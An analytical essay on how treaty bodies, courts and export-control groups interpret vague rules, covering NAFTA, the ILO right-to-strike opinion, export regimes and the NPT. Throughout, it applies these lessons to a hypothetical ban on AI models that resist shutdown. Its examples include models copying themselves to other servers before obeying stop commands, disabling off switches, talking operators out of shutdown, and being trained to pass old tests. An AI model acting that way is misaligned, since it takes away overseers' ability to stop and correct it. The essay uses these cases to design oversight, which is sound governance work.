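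Imagine again a treaty that bans AI models that "resist shutdown". If all the parties declare that a software fault does not count as resistance, they are choosing between two possible meanings of the word, which is interpretation. If they declare that the ban covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, they are adding a condition with no basis in the text, which looks like amendment. A declaration that a model "resists" only if it has disabled its off switch at least twice would fall somewhere between interpretation and amendment.

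This distinction matters less under general treaty law than it did under NAFTA, because parties can amend a treaty by agreement in almost any form unless the treaty requires otherwise. It matters mainly within each country. If a parliament approved a ban on all models that resist shutdown, and ministers then exempted most of them by signing an "interpretation", the ministers would have changed the law without the parliament's approval.

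### Parties that are also defendants

The 2018 conclusions contain no rule on pending cases. Canada argued in *Pope & Talbot* that an interpretation states what the treaty always meant, so it must also apply to past events and pending cases. The EU's Court of Justice gives a similar reason for applying its rulings to the past, but Canada, unlike that court, had money at stake in the answer.

The NAFTA governments also had reasons to want a generous standard, because each had companies investing in the other two countries. This could have been a safeguard, since a government that wanted to escape one case needed the agreement of two others whose investors might suffer. By 2001, however, investors were suing all three governments, and Methanex alone was claiming almost $1 billion from the United States. The governments now shared an interest in a narrow reading, and the investors had no seat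 on the Commission.

The EU and Canada tried to correct some of these problems in their 2016 trade agreement. It lists the conduct that counts as unfair, including denial of justice, manifest arbitrariness and abusive treatment, so a tribunal has less need to guess at custom. A joint committee can adopt binding interpretations and choose the date from which they apply. The Court of Justice approved the agreement's investment court in 2019 on the understanding that new interpretations would not affect cases investors had already brought. No tribunal has applied the clause yet, because the investment court cannot start work until every EU member state has ratified the agreement.

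The World Trade Organization has a similar power but has never used it. Three-quarters of its members, about 125 governments, can adopt an interpretation of its agreements, but members prefer to decide by consensus, and a country that benefits from an unclear rule has little reason to help clarify it. Members can also agree on a meaning without following the formal procedure. In 2001 ministers agreed that a "reasonable interval" before new product rules take effect normally means at least six months. The WTO's Appellate Body held in 2012 that this was not a formal interpretation, because the responsible council had never recommended it. It still took the statement into account as a subsequent agreement and reached the same conclusion.

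### A joint interpretation clause in an AI ban

Suppose five countries, including the United States and China, ban models that resist shutdown and let a commission of ministers issue binding interpretations by unanimous vote. A tribunal then clears a model that copies itself to another server before obeying each stop command, reasoning that the original did shut down. If this alarms all five governments, their ministers can declare within weeks that copying counts as resistance, whereas a formal amendment could take years.

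If the model was the best in one of the five countries and that country's government refused to sign, the clause would have no effect. The tribunal's lenient reading would stand, however worried the other four governments were. Majority voting would remove the veto, but a major power that lost an important vote might leave the treaty. The WTO's experience also suggests that governments that can overrule a tribunal by vote may not do so.

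The clause would be most dangerous if all five governments wanted a weaker ban. Suppose a tribunal read "resists" strictly, and its ruling would take the leading model in each country off the market. The governments' ministers could declare that a model resists only if its developer intended it to, and hardly any developer intends that. No parliament would vote on the declaration, and a tribunal that followed *ADF* would not ask whether it was really an amendment. Unlike the investors in the NAFTA cases, who had lawyers to object, the people an AI ban protects would probably not be parties to the case.

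A treaty could reduce this danger by letting ministers tighten the ban by interpretation, but requiring the full amendment procedure to clear a model that a tribunal had already found illegal. It would then take longer to correct a tribunal that had banned a harmless model by mistake, but for a red line that is probably better than risking the clearance of a dangerous one. The treaty could also require ministers to publish a draft and their reasons a month in advance, except in emergencies.

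Whatever the procedure, the ministers should avoid the NAFTA note's mistake of replacing one vague term with another. If they declared that "resists" means "deliberately evades", the next tribunal would have to decide what a model does deliberately. They could instead declare that a model resists if it is still running a minute after a stop command in more than one of 10,000 trials. That would leave much less to argue about, although testers would still have to agree on which trials to run.

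## The right to strike: an expert committee's reading rejected, then taken to the World Court

The NAFTA tribunals could order governments to pay, but an expert treaty body, a committee of independent specialists that monitors a treaty but is not a court, can only publish its reading, which others can reject. For 37 years, employers in the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, rejected one such body's reading that a 1948 convention protects the right to strike. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), an advisory opinion of 21 May, concluded that the convention does protect that right.

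### Forty years of reading strikes into the convention

Convention No. 87, on freedom of association, has 158 parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations’ top court says right to strike is protected* (2026). The convention does not contain the word "strike". Article 3 gives organisations of workers and employers the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes".

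Governments, employers and unions all vote in the ILO. On its Governing Body, which runs the organisation between annual conferences, governments have 28 seats and the other two groups have 14 each. Three committees do most of the work of checking whether countries keep to the conventions they have ratified:

- The Committee of Experts, currently 20 people who serve as individuals, reviews governments' reports and comments on them.
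- The Committee on Freedom of Association, with six members from each of the three groups, examines complaints.
- The Committee on Standards, made up of delegates from the three groups, discusses selected cases at the annual conference, starting from the Committee of Experts' comments.

The reading developed over four decades. In 1952, in a case about British-ruled Jamaica, the Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights but took no position on whether Convention 87 protected it. In 1959 the Committee of Experts saw only "a possibility" that a strike ban might breach the convention. By 1983 it considered a general ban incompatible with freedom of association, and in 1992 it found that the right to organise activities under Article 3 "includes recourse to strikes". Five commissions of inquiry, which the ILO appoints for its most serious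 complaints, reached the same view. One examined Poland after its communist government suppressed the Solidarity union.

Few people objected to the committee's reading at first. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* describes a growing "culture of recognition" inside the ILO. The reading was useful against communist governments, which may be why Western employers did not openly challenge it until 1989.

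### The employers refuse

The employers argued that neither the text nor the drafting history implied a right to strike. They also argued that the Committee of Experts had no authority to interpret conventions, because the ILO's constitution gives that job to the International Court of Justice.

If the second objection were right, a committee could not check whether a country respects unions' "activities", because checking requires deciding what the word covers. The Committee of Experts made this point in 2014. It accepted that its opinions were not binding, and said their persuasive value came from its impartiality, experience and expertise.

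By then the dispute had shut down part of the system. Each year the employers' and workers' groups agree on a list of cases for the Committee on Standards. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case that involved a right to strike, so the two groups could not agree on a list and the committee examined no cases. As a result, it did not question governments accused of tolerating forced labour or child labour either.

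The Committee on Standards resumed its work the next year but has left strikes out of its conclusions ever since. If a government jailed the organisers of a peaceful strike, the Committee of Experts would find a breach of the convention. The Committee on Standards could criticise the arrests but would not say whether the convention protected the strike.

Under Article 37(1) of the ILO constitution, any dispute about the meaning of a convention goes to the International Court of Justice "for decision". The ILO had last asked for such an interpretation in 1932, when the Court's predecessor considered a convention on night work by women. In July 2023 the leader of the workers' group asked the Governing Body to use Article 37 again, in a letter that the International Labour Organization (2023) later included in its file for the Court.

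The letter proposed two questions, whether Convention 87 protects the right to strike and whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find such a right in the convention and specify its limits. The Governing Body dropped the second question before voting on 10 November 2023, so the employers' challenge to the Committee's competence never reached the judges.

### "Activities" and two other treaties

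The Court followed the Vienna Convention's rules in order. It began with the ordinary meaning of "activities", which it took to cover any action in pursuit of an objective. Under Article 10 of the labour convention, the organisations exist to further and defend their members' interests, and a strike is one of the main ways unions do that. The Court concluded that strikes can count as activities. It found nothing in the text that excluded them, and thought that protecting them suited the labour convention's purpose.

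This is plausible, but "activities" is so broad that it would also cover a boycott or a factory occupation. The Court answered that Article 8 requires unions to respect the law of the land, and it left others to settle the limits of the right.

The Court then looked for later practice showing that the parties agreed. Most had accepted the supervisory bodies' reading, but several had opposed it, so there was no agreement. Governments' positions had also shifted during the case. Britain withdrew its written statement in October 2024, three months after a change of government, and the United States withdrew its statement in September 2025.

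The Court next considered other international law that applies between the parties, relying on two human rights treaties of 1966. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expressly protects the right to strike. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions only freedom of association, but for more than 25 years its monitoring body, the Human Rights Committee, has read that freedom to include strikes.

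Not every party to Convention 87 has joined these covenants, and in 2006 a WTO panel had refused to consider a treaty that some WTO members had not ratified. The International Court took the more flexible view that another treaty can count if it expresses the parties' common understanding. Only four parties to Convention 87 belong to neither covenant. The Court examined what each had told the ILO and found that the Comoros, Cuba and Kiribati seemed to accept the right to strike. Saint Lucia had never objected to it, which the Court also treated as acceptance.

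This part of the opinion is hard to reconcile with the one before it. The Court had just found that opposition from several states prevented any agreement on the meaning of Convention 87, and it now found a "common understanding" among the same states. It noted that Costa Rica and Switzerland, which opposed the reading, had accepted the economic covenant's article on strikes without reservation. But they could accept a right to strike in that covenant and consistently deny that Convention 87 contained one. In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) agrees with the Court's conclusion but questions how its reasoning fits with the consent of states.

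The economic covenant can also support the opposite reading, because it protects strikes separately from the right to form unions. This suggests that its drafters did not think the right to form unions included the right to strike. The Human Rights Committee reasoned similarly in 1986, when a majority held in a case from Alberta, Canada, that the civil covenant did not protect strikes, though the Committee later changed its position.

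### The drafting history and the vote

UN Geneva (2026) reports that the employers relied heavily on the drafting history. Before the 1948 conference, the ILO's secretariat had asked governments whether recognising public officials' right of association should leave open the question of their right to strike. Most said yes. The secretariat then remarked that several governments had emphasised, "justifiably it would appear", that the convention would not deal with the right to strike, and it left the subject out of the draft.

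The Court called this history inconclusive because the questionnaire concerned only public officials. But the secretariat's remark was not limited to them, and a few governments had also wanted to keep strikes in general out of the convention. The employers' argument from this history was stronger than their argument from the text.

The judges voted ten to four, with Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin and Mahmoud Hmoud each writing a dissenting opinion. The governments in the minority were Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland, whose main argument was that the word "strike" does not appear in the convention, according to *O direito de greve*.

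### How much "great weight" weighs

The Court also had to decide how much weight to give the supervisory bodies' reading. It had considered expert committees' readings before, and it cited two of those cases in this opinion.

In 1996 Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, expelled Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman who had lived there for 32 years. Guinea sued on his behalf, partly under the civil covenant, which allows a state to expel a foreigner who is there lawfully only by a decision "in accordance with law". In 2010 the Court held that the law must itself be compatible with the covenant and that the expulsion must not be arbitrary. It noted that the Human Rights Committee's case law supported this. The Court said it "should ascribe great weight" to the committee's interpretation because the committee is independent, states created it to supervise this particular treaty,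 and people and governments need the law to be clear and consistent. Guinea won, and the Court later awarded $95,000 in compensation.

In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), the Court instead rejected an expert committee's reading. During a diplomatic crisis in June 2017, the Emirates gave Qatari residents and visitors 14 days to leave. Qatar sued under the convention against racial discrimination, which covers discrimination based on "national or ethnic origin". The committee that monitors the convention had declared in 2004 that treating people differently because of their citizenship can be a form of racial discrimination. The Court dismissed the case by eleven votes to six, holding that "national origin" does not include current nationality, since a person can change nationality but not origin. It mentioned the committee's view and the *Diallo* passage but explained little about why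 it disagreed with the committee.

In the strike opinion, the Court wrote that it "may" give great weight to the ILO bodies' pronouncements, which is weaker than the "should" of *Diallo*, and repeated that it need not follow them. It treated them as a supplementary means of interpretation. The Court had already concluded from the text and the covenants that the convention protects strikes, so the pronouncements only confirmed that result. *Qatar* suggests the Court could have found a right to strike even if the ILO bodies had spent sixty years denying one.

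The Human Rights Committee, an expert body, did more for the result at an earlier stage by reading the civil covenant as protecting the right to strike. Without that reading, the covenant would have been only a treaty about freedom of association that didn't mention strikes, much like Convention 87.

Judge Dalveer Bhandari, who voted with the majority, thought "great weight" was the wrong standard. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the world unite and strike* reports his argument that the standard suits human rights committees, whose role is close to a court's, but not a system in which employers and unions take part. The objection is reasonable for the Committee on Freedom of Association, whose members come from governments, employers and unions. It is weaker for the Committee of Experts, whose members serve as individuals, although the Governing Body appoints them.

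The Court was also impressed that the ILO bodies had converged on one reading. But the Committee on Freedom of Association had endorsed the Committee of Experts' view in the 1960s, and regional human rights courts have since cited the ILO bodies. Some of the agreement therefore comes from one body adopting another's reading.

### What the opinion left open

The Court did not decide the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right. Mondaq's *International Court Confirms A “Right To Strike” But Leaves Open Key Questions* (2026) lists remaining questions, such as who may strike, whether political and solidarity strikes count, and which authority decides.

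British law forbids workers to strike in support of another company's employees. The Committee of Experts has criticised this ban for decades, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted it in 2014 under its own convention. *‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026) discusses what the World Court's opinion means for Britain, but the opinion does not settle whether the ban breaches Convention 87. Because the Governing Body withdrew the question about the Committee of Experts' authority, employers can accept that the right to strike exists and still reject everything the committee says about its limits.

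The ILO expected its Governing Body to consider the opinion at its 358th session in November, according to Third World Network. Arab News' *Former Togo PM re-elected as UN labor agency chief* and The Rio Times' *UN Labour Body Re-Elects Togo's Houngbo* (2026), both reports on the session, cover only Gilbert Houngbo's re-election as ILO head and mention no decision on strikes. A clearer sign will probably come at the next annual conference, when the Committee on Standards must decide whether to address strikes in its conclusions again.

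Advisory opinions are not legally binding, though the workers' group can argue from the words "for decision" in the ILO's constitution that the organisation itself must accept this one. The Daily Tribune's *Labor group seeks stronger protection for striking workers* (2026) reports that in December a coalition of Philippine unions cited the opinion when it asked Congress to stop employers from dismissing or suing peaceful strikers. A sugar company had just lost a claim for 64.76 million pesos in damages over a 14-day strike, but the unions feared that the threat of such lawsuits would still keep workers from striking.

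### General Comment 24: a refusal with no court to go to

A reading by the Human Rights Committee was also rejected, and nobody could take that dispute to a court. States often join a treaty with reservations, which exclude or change how some of its terms apply to them. The United States, for example, joined the civil covenant in 1992 but reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed as minors, which the covenant forbids.

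In General Comment 24, published in November 1994, the committee claimed that it had to determine whether a reservation was compatible with the covenant's object and purpose. It said a state that made an incompatible reservation would normally remain bound by the whole covenant, as though it had never made the reservation.

The United States, Britain and France objected. The American government replied that its reservations were part of its consent, so if they were invalid, its whole ratification might be too. Britain accepted that the committee had to form a view of reservations to do its work, but denied that this view was binding. France insisted that, unless the treaty provided otherwise, only the parties could decide whether a reservation was compatible with it.

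The committee went ahead anyway. Trinidad and Tobago had accepted its complaints procedure with a reservation that excluded prisoners on death row. In 1999 the committee declared the reservation invalid and agreed to consider a condemned man's complaint. The government left the procedure the next year, which closed it to every other prisoner in the country. The United States kept its reservation and stopped executing juvenile offenders only in 2005, when its Supreme Court found the practice unconstitutional.

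In 2011 the International Law Commission proposed a compromise. Under it, monitoring bodies may assess reservations, but their assessments have no more legal force than their ordinary work. A state that makes an invalid reservation is presumed to be bound by the treaty without the benefit of that reservation, unless it makes clear that it did not intend this. The covenant has no clause like the ILO's Article 37, so no court has decided whether the committee or the three governments were right.

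### Why some unbinding readings succeed

The committees in these disputes were all expert, so expertise alone does not explain why some readings succeeded. The Committee of Experts started with a cautious suggestion and spent decades applying it to particular countries, while most governments came to accept it. General Comment 24 set out a general rule about the limits of states' own consent, and three powerful governments rejected it almost at once. The reading of "activities" was also easier to defend from the text than the reading of "national origin" that the Court rejected in *Qatar*.

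A scientific panel that interprets an AI ban would face similar problems. Suppose a treaty forbids models that resist shutdown, and its panel decides that a model "resists" if it tries to talk its operator out of switching it off. Two governments whose companies sell such models reject this interpretation. If the treaty provides no way to take the dispute to court, the two governments can keep licensing the models indefinitely while the panel keeps condemning them.

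Article 37 allowed disputes to be referred to the Court, but the referral came 34 years after the employers' first challenge, partly because it needed a majority on the Governing Body. An AI treaty should therefore let the panel or any single party refer a dispute, and the referral should include the question of whether the panel has the authority to interpret the ban. The Court also took 30 months to answer a request marked urgent, so for a red line the panel's reading should probably apply until the court rules. This would give the panel a lot of power, and the court would need a short deadline to keep a mistaken reading from blocking harmless models for years.

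A national safety institute would have a weaker claim to be followed, because one government appoints its staff and the other parties never gave it a role under the treaty. Its test results could still deserve great weight as evidence of what a model did, such as how often it argued with its operators. But whether arguing counts as resistance is a legal question, on which the institute's engineers have no special expertise.

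## Export control groups: consulting before undercutting another state's refusal

Governments that would never let an outside body interpret their rules may still agree to talk before one of them allows what another has refused. Countries that sell weapons-related technology do this through four informal groups, none of which has a court or an expert committee:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material and equipment. It began in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device.
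- The Australia Group, founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, covers goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, covers missiles, drones and their parts.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips.

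Each group agrees by consensus on guidelines and a list of goods. Members write the list into national law, and their officials decide whether to license each sale. The groups are voluntary and nonbinding, and each member decides how to interpret the shared decisions, according to *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Few of these controls are red lines. The MTCR stresses that its export licences are not bans, though its members prohibit outright the sale of factories for complete missiles. But officials applying the guidelines have to interpret vague wording, as anyone applying a vague ban does. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) tell a government to refuse a sale if "a significant risk of diversion exists", and leave the decision to its "sole and sovereign judgment". One country may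 consider the risk significant because the buyer is a new company with no customers, while another may want evidence that the buyer has links to a weapons programme.

### How the no-undercut rule works

Without coordination, a buyer could apply to one country after another until it found a lenient one. The Australia Group, the MTCR and the NSG therefore have a no-undercut rule, a commitment not to approve what another member has refused without consulting that member first. It works like this:

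1. A member refuses to license the sale of a listed item and notifies the others.
2. The refusal stays live until it expires or the member withdraws it.
3. Another member receives an application and checks whether the sale is "essentially identical" to one with a live refusal.
4. If it is, the second member consults the first.
5. The second member then makes its own decision, which can still be to approve the sale.

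For chemicals and biological agents, the Australia Group defines "essentially identical" as the same substance. For equipment, the term means the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same recipient. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the recipient must also be the same for chemicals. If it need not be, a refusal to sell a chemical to one suspicious firm would require consultation before a sale to any other buyer. The rule does not cover refusals to export unlisted goods, which members may block if they suspect a weapons use.

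Officials have not always described the duty in the same way. In 1999 the US export bureau, then called BXA, wrote that other NSG members "should" honour a refusal and could consult if they disagreed. That puts more pressure on the second country than a bare duty to consult. The NSG's own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), mentions only consultation. (The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites and circulates the group's papers.)

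A refusal can also affect later decisions. Under the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), which contains the NSG's dual-use guidelines, members consider whether anyone has refused the buyer before. For especially sensitive nuclear technology, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) calls for restraint if more than one member has a refusal in force against organisations in the buyer's country.

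The European Union has turned the no-undercut rule into binding law for its member states. The authority that refused a sale has ten working days to say whether a newly proposed sale is essentially identical, and if it doesn't answer, the law treats the new sale as different. A country that approves the new sale after consulting must explain its decision to the other member states. Authorities must also review their refusals within three years and renew, amend or revoke them.

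### One sale under two rules

Wassenaar has no such rule. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011), a refusal does not oblige other members to refuse similar sales. A member only has to notify the others after it approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years. This requirement applies only to the more sensitive dual-use goods, which made up about a quarter of the dual-use list in 2002.

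Suppose Japan refuses on 1 March to sell a precision machine tool to a factory in a country outside the groups, because it suspects the factory makes parts for nuclear weapons. The factory then orders a nearly identical machine from a Swiss company, which applies for a licence on 1 May.

If the NSG rule applies, Swiss officials find Japan's refusal in the group's database and ask Japan for its reasons. Japan might tell them that the factory lied about an earlier purchase. Switzerland can still approve the sale, but it has to hear Japan's case before the machine leaves.

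Under Wassenaar's rule, Japan should report its refusal by 31 March if possible and by 30 April at the latest. Switzerland can approve the sale on 1 May without contacting Japan, and then has until 30 June to notify the other members. By then the machine could be running in the factory. If the factory had instead applied in both countries on the same day, Switzerland could have approved the sale in April without knowing that Japan had refused it.

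Notice after a sale cannot stop it, but it may embarrass a government that often undercuts others, and it tells members what a suspicious buyer now owns.

### How well members keep the rules

The best public evidence is old, because the groups keep their exchanges confidential. GAO found in 2002 that between 45% and 65% of members, depending on the group, had never reported a refusal. Three countries accounted for 66% of the 951 refusals reported to all four groups. The United States had failed to report 27 refusals to the Australia Group. The State Department argued that the reporting rule didn't cover them because the reasons for them were unrelated to chemical and biological weapons, but the group's secretariat disagreed.

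A member with no reported refusals isn't necessarily breaking the rules, since it may receive few applications. But officials in Australia, France and Japan discouraged companies from applying for licences they were unlikely to get, and these informal refusals were never reported to the other members.

Reports often arrived late, too. Wassenaar's members met the reporting deadlines only about 36% of the time, though its secretariat warned that the data were incomplete. The head of one group told the auditors that even a month's delay gave a buyer plenty of time to find another seller.

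The auditors could not establish how often members undercut each other. The three groups with a no-undercut rule didn't collect information on approved sales, so a member that had refused a sale might never learn that another had approved it. Wassenaar collected information on approvals, but only as six-monthly totals too general to reveal an undercut. One State Department official called the system "self-policing" and based on trust.

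The State Department replied that the audit had found nothing significant to the spread of weapons. Experts also credited the groups with helping to end missile programmes in countries such as Argentina and South Africa, although diplomacy and sanctions probably helped too. The rules therefore seem useful among governments that want the same result, but there is little evidence that they restrain a government that badly wants a sale.

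### Russia's fuel and China's reactors

Two nuclear sales show what happened when an NSG member wanted to supply a country that did not meet the group's condition for sales. Since 1992, members have agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to buyers that accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear activities. The condition does not apply to the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, do not accept inspections of all their nuclear activities.

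In December 2000, 32 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 34 members declared at a special meeting that Russia's planned shipment of fuel to India's Tarapur power station would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia sent the fuel the next month anyway, and the others could only protest. Russia relied on an exception for supplies "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities", which the *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) still contain.

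China's dispute was over whether an old agreement covered new reactors. China had built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build a second before it joined the NSG in 2004. For a country that joins late, the guidelines apply the inspection condition only to agreements made after it joined, so the first two reactors were allowed. But in 2010 China confirmed that it would build a third and a fourth, and maintained that an earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States argued that this exemption covered only the projects China had disclosed when it joined, and that more reactors would need the group's consent.

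China's reading had some support in the text. The guidelines exempt older "agreements or contracts", which suggests that an agreement can count without a contract for a particular reactor. But on that reading, a country could sign a general promise of cooperation the week before it joined and exempt decades of future sales. The American reading better fits the exemption's purpose, which was presumably to let countries finish what they had already promised.

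No member could get a ruling on the question, because the NSG decides by consensus and China could have blocked any finding against it. The two reactors began producing power in 2016 and 2017, and China has since built two larger ones in Karachi and started a fifth at Chashma. Other members were also in a weak position to complain, because in 2008 they had made an exception for India at American urging, although that exception had the whole group's consent.

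Consultation would have changed little in either case, since Russia and China knew what the others thought. A no-undercut rule helps when a government lacks information or hasn't considered another's reasons.

### The blockage at Wassenaar and the controls on AI chips

The control lists can also diverge. After Wassenaar's members changed their list in December 2000, the EU adopted the changes within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt them all. The United States was still slow two decades later. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023) until October 2023.

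A bigger problem now is that members struggle to agree on changes at all. Western governments complain that Russia, a Wassenaar member, has blocked most proposals to control new technologies since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several members have therefore adopted similar controls outside the group. Britain, France, Spain and Canada, among others, restricted exports of quantum computers and certain chipmaking technology. The United States did the same in September 2024 and exempted many sales to countries with equivalent controls. The EU added such items to its common list in November 2025.

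These parallel controls avoid Russia's veto, but no published no-undercut rule covers all the countries involved. Countries outside the arrangement may also see the controls more as one bloc's policy than as shared rules.

Countries share even less agreed text on AI chip controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make such equipment, introduced their own controls in July and September 2023. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. It didn't need permission from the allies it had pressed to restrict their own companies.

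At the start of 2002, the Wassenaar Arrangement's threshold for requiring a licence to export a computer was 28,000 million theoretical operations per second, but GAO reports that the United States used an exception to let companies sell much faster machines to countries such as China and Russia without one. When President George W. Bush announced that January that he would raise the American limit from 85,000 to 190,000, several members accused the United States of acting alone. Eight months later, the whole group agreed to 190,000. If a large seller relaxes its interpretation, the others lose business by keeping theirs, so a shared threshold can end up wherever the most permissive large country puts it.

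### A no-undercut rule for AI models

Countries that share an AI ban could adopt this consultation rule without giving any one country the final say. Suppose Britain and South Korea both ban models that resist shutdown. A British regulator finds that a model disabled its off switch in 40 of 1,000 trials and refuses to clear it. Within a day, it notifies South Korea of the refusal and sends its reasons and test records. When the developer applies in Seoul, the Korean regulator has to consult the British one before deciding. If the Korean regulator still clears the model, it publishes its reasons.

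Wassenaar's version would be nearly useless here. A company can offer a model to millions of people within hours of approval. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, nobody can reliably recall the copies. The consultation has to come before approval, with a deadline so that the British regulator can't block the model by staying silent. Ten working days might be enough to examine existing records. If the British regulator didn't reply, South Korea should still have to address its written reasons for refusing.

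Undercutting would be easier to detect with AI models than in the export groups, because the public release of a model is hard to hide. A company's internal use of a model, or a sale to an army, would be less visible. The rule should also cover informal refusals, so that a regulator that privately advised a developer to withdraw its application after a bad test would have to report that advice.

The export rule also protects a refusal only if it comes before another state's approval. If South Korea had cleared the model before Britain tested it, South Korea would have had no refusal to consult Britain about. An exported machine tool may be impossible to recall by the time another state refuses it, but a regulator can often still restrict a model that a company runs on its own servers. A later British refusal should therefore oblige South Korea to review its clearance.

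The hardest part would be deciding when a retrained model is "essentially identical" to the refused one. There are at least three possible tests:

- **The same weights.** This is easy to check, but even a little extra training changes the weights, so a developer could avoid the rule in an afternoon.
- **The same origin.** The rule would cover every model the developer made by further training the refused one. This is much harder to avoid, but it includes versions in which the developer has fixed the fault. It could also miss a new model trained to imitate the refused model's answers.
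- **The same behaviour.** This is closest to the Australia Group's "specifications and performance" and to what the ban is about. However, a regulator has to test the new version before it knows whether the rule applies, and a developer could train the model to pass the old test.

A combination would probably work best. Regulators could presume that any model derived from the refused one, or trained mainly on its answers, is essentially identical until the developer shows that the forbidden behaviour is gone. Since the rule requires only consultation, a broad definition would delay a harmless model only briefly, while a narrow one could let a dangerous model through unexamined.

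The Australia Group's same-recipient condition should not apply to a model on general sale. Its guidelines on components are more useful, because they prevent a seller from avoiding controls by putting a controlled part into an uncontrolled product, if that part is the main element and the buyer could remove it. Similarly, the rule should cover an office assistant built around the refused model, whatever name the company sells it under.

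Evidence that the developer fixed the fault would have to come from new prompts and enough trials. Suppose the Korean regulator runs 200 trials on the retrained model and sees no resistance. That result would be extremely unlikely if the model still resisted at the old rate of 4%. But if retraining had only reduced the rate to 1%, the regulator would see no resistance about 13% of the time. It would need about 300 trials to bring that chance below 5%, and more if the ban tolerated even less resistance. The two regulators should agree on the number of trials before the developer submits the retrained model, while neither knows whom it will favour.

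## The right to enrich uranium: rival readings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

For more than twenty years, Iran and the United States have disagreed about whether the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gives Iran a right to enrich uranium. Each side knows the other's arguments, so consulting each other, as members of export control groups do, would add little. No court or committee can choose between the readings. In 2015 they and five other governments made a deal that limited Iran's enrichment without deciding whether Iran had a right to it.

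Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3% to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and the same machines can make fuel or bomb material. Most of the work comes early, so a plant that has reached 60% has already done about 99% of the work needed for 90%.

### What Article IV promises

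Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all parties except the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (Article III). The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* describes the right to peaceful nuclear energy as part of what these parties got in return.

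Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", without discrimination and "in conformity with Articles I and II". (Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons.) *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the Inalienable Right* (Pandey, 2026) points out that Article IV neither specifically recognises a right to enrichment nor prohibits it.

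### The case for a right to enrich

Iran and many non-aligned states read "production and use of nuclear energy" to include making the fuel. Article III supports this reading. It lets countries supply states without nuclear weapons with equipment for producing "special fissionable material", which includes enriched uranium, as long as the material is under inspection. It would be odd for the treaty to regulate trade in enrichment equipment if it gave most of its members no right to enrich.

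The drafting history also supports Iran's position. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear policy, recounts that the negotiators argued about what it means to "manufacture" a weapon and agreed on criteria based on purpose. In July 1968 William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate that enriching uranium under inspection for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have since built enrichment plants, and other parties to the treaty have generally accepted them.

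The parties meet every five years to review the treaty. In 2000 and 2010 they agreed, with American support, to respect each country's nuclear energy choices and "fuel cycle policies". In 2006 the summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, applied almost the same words to Iran.

All this is good evidence that the NPT does not forbid peaceful enrichment under inspection. It is weaker evidence for a right that other countries must respect, because countries may tolerate an activity without promising never to oppose it.

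### The case against it

The United States denies that any specific right to enrich exists. Wendy Sherman, its chief negotiator with Iran, told the Senate in 2013 that Article IV does not mention enrichment. She acknowledged that countries such as Japan and Germany read the article differently.

According to the law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, the drafters deliberately left enrichment out of the treaty because naming it would have given every state legal authority to develop the whole fuel cycle. Critics of Iran's reading also point out that the drafters did not adopt proposals by Mexico and Spain for stronger promises of access to nuclear technology. Those proposals were mainly about what suppliers had to share, so their failure is weak evidence of what a country may build for itself.

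The argument from the treaty's purpose is stronger. The NPT exists to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and an unlimited right to enrich could let any member come within weeks of having bomb material without breaking the treaty. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, praise the Trump administration for opposing enrichment in Iran but ask whether it will help Saudi Arabia enrich. If the administration did, its objection to Iran would look more like distrust of one government than a reading of Article IV.

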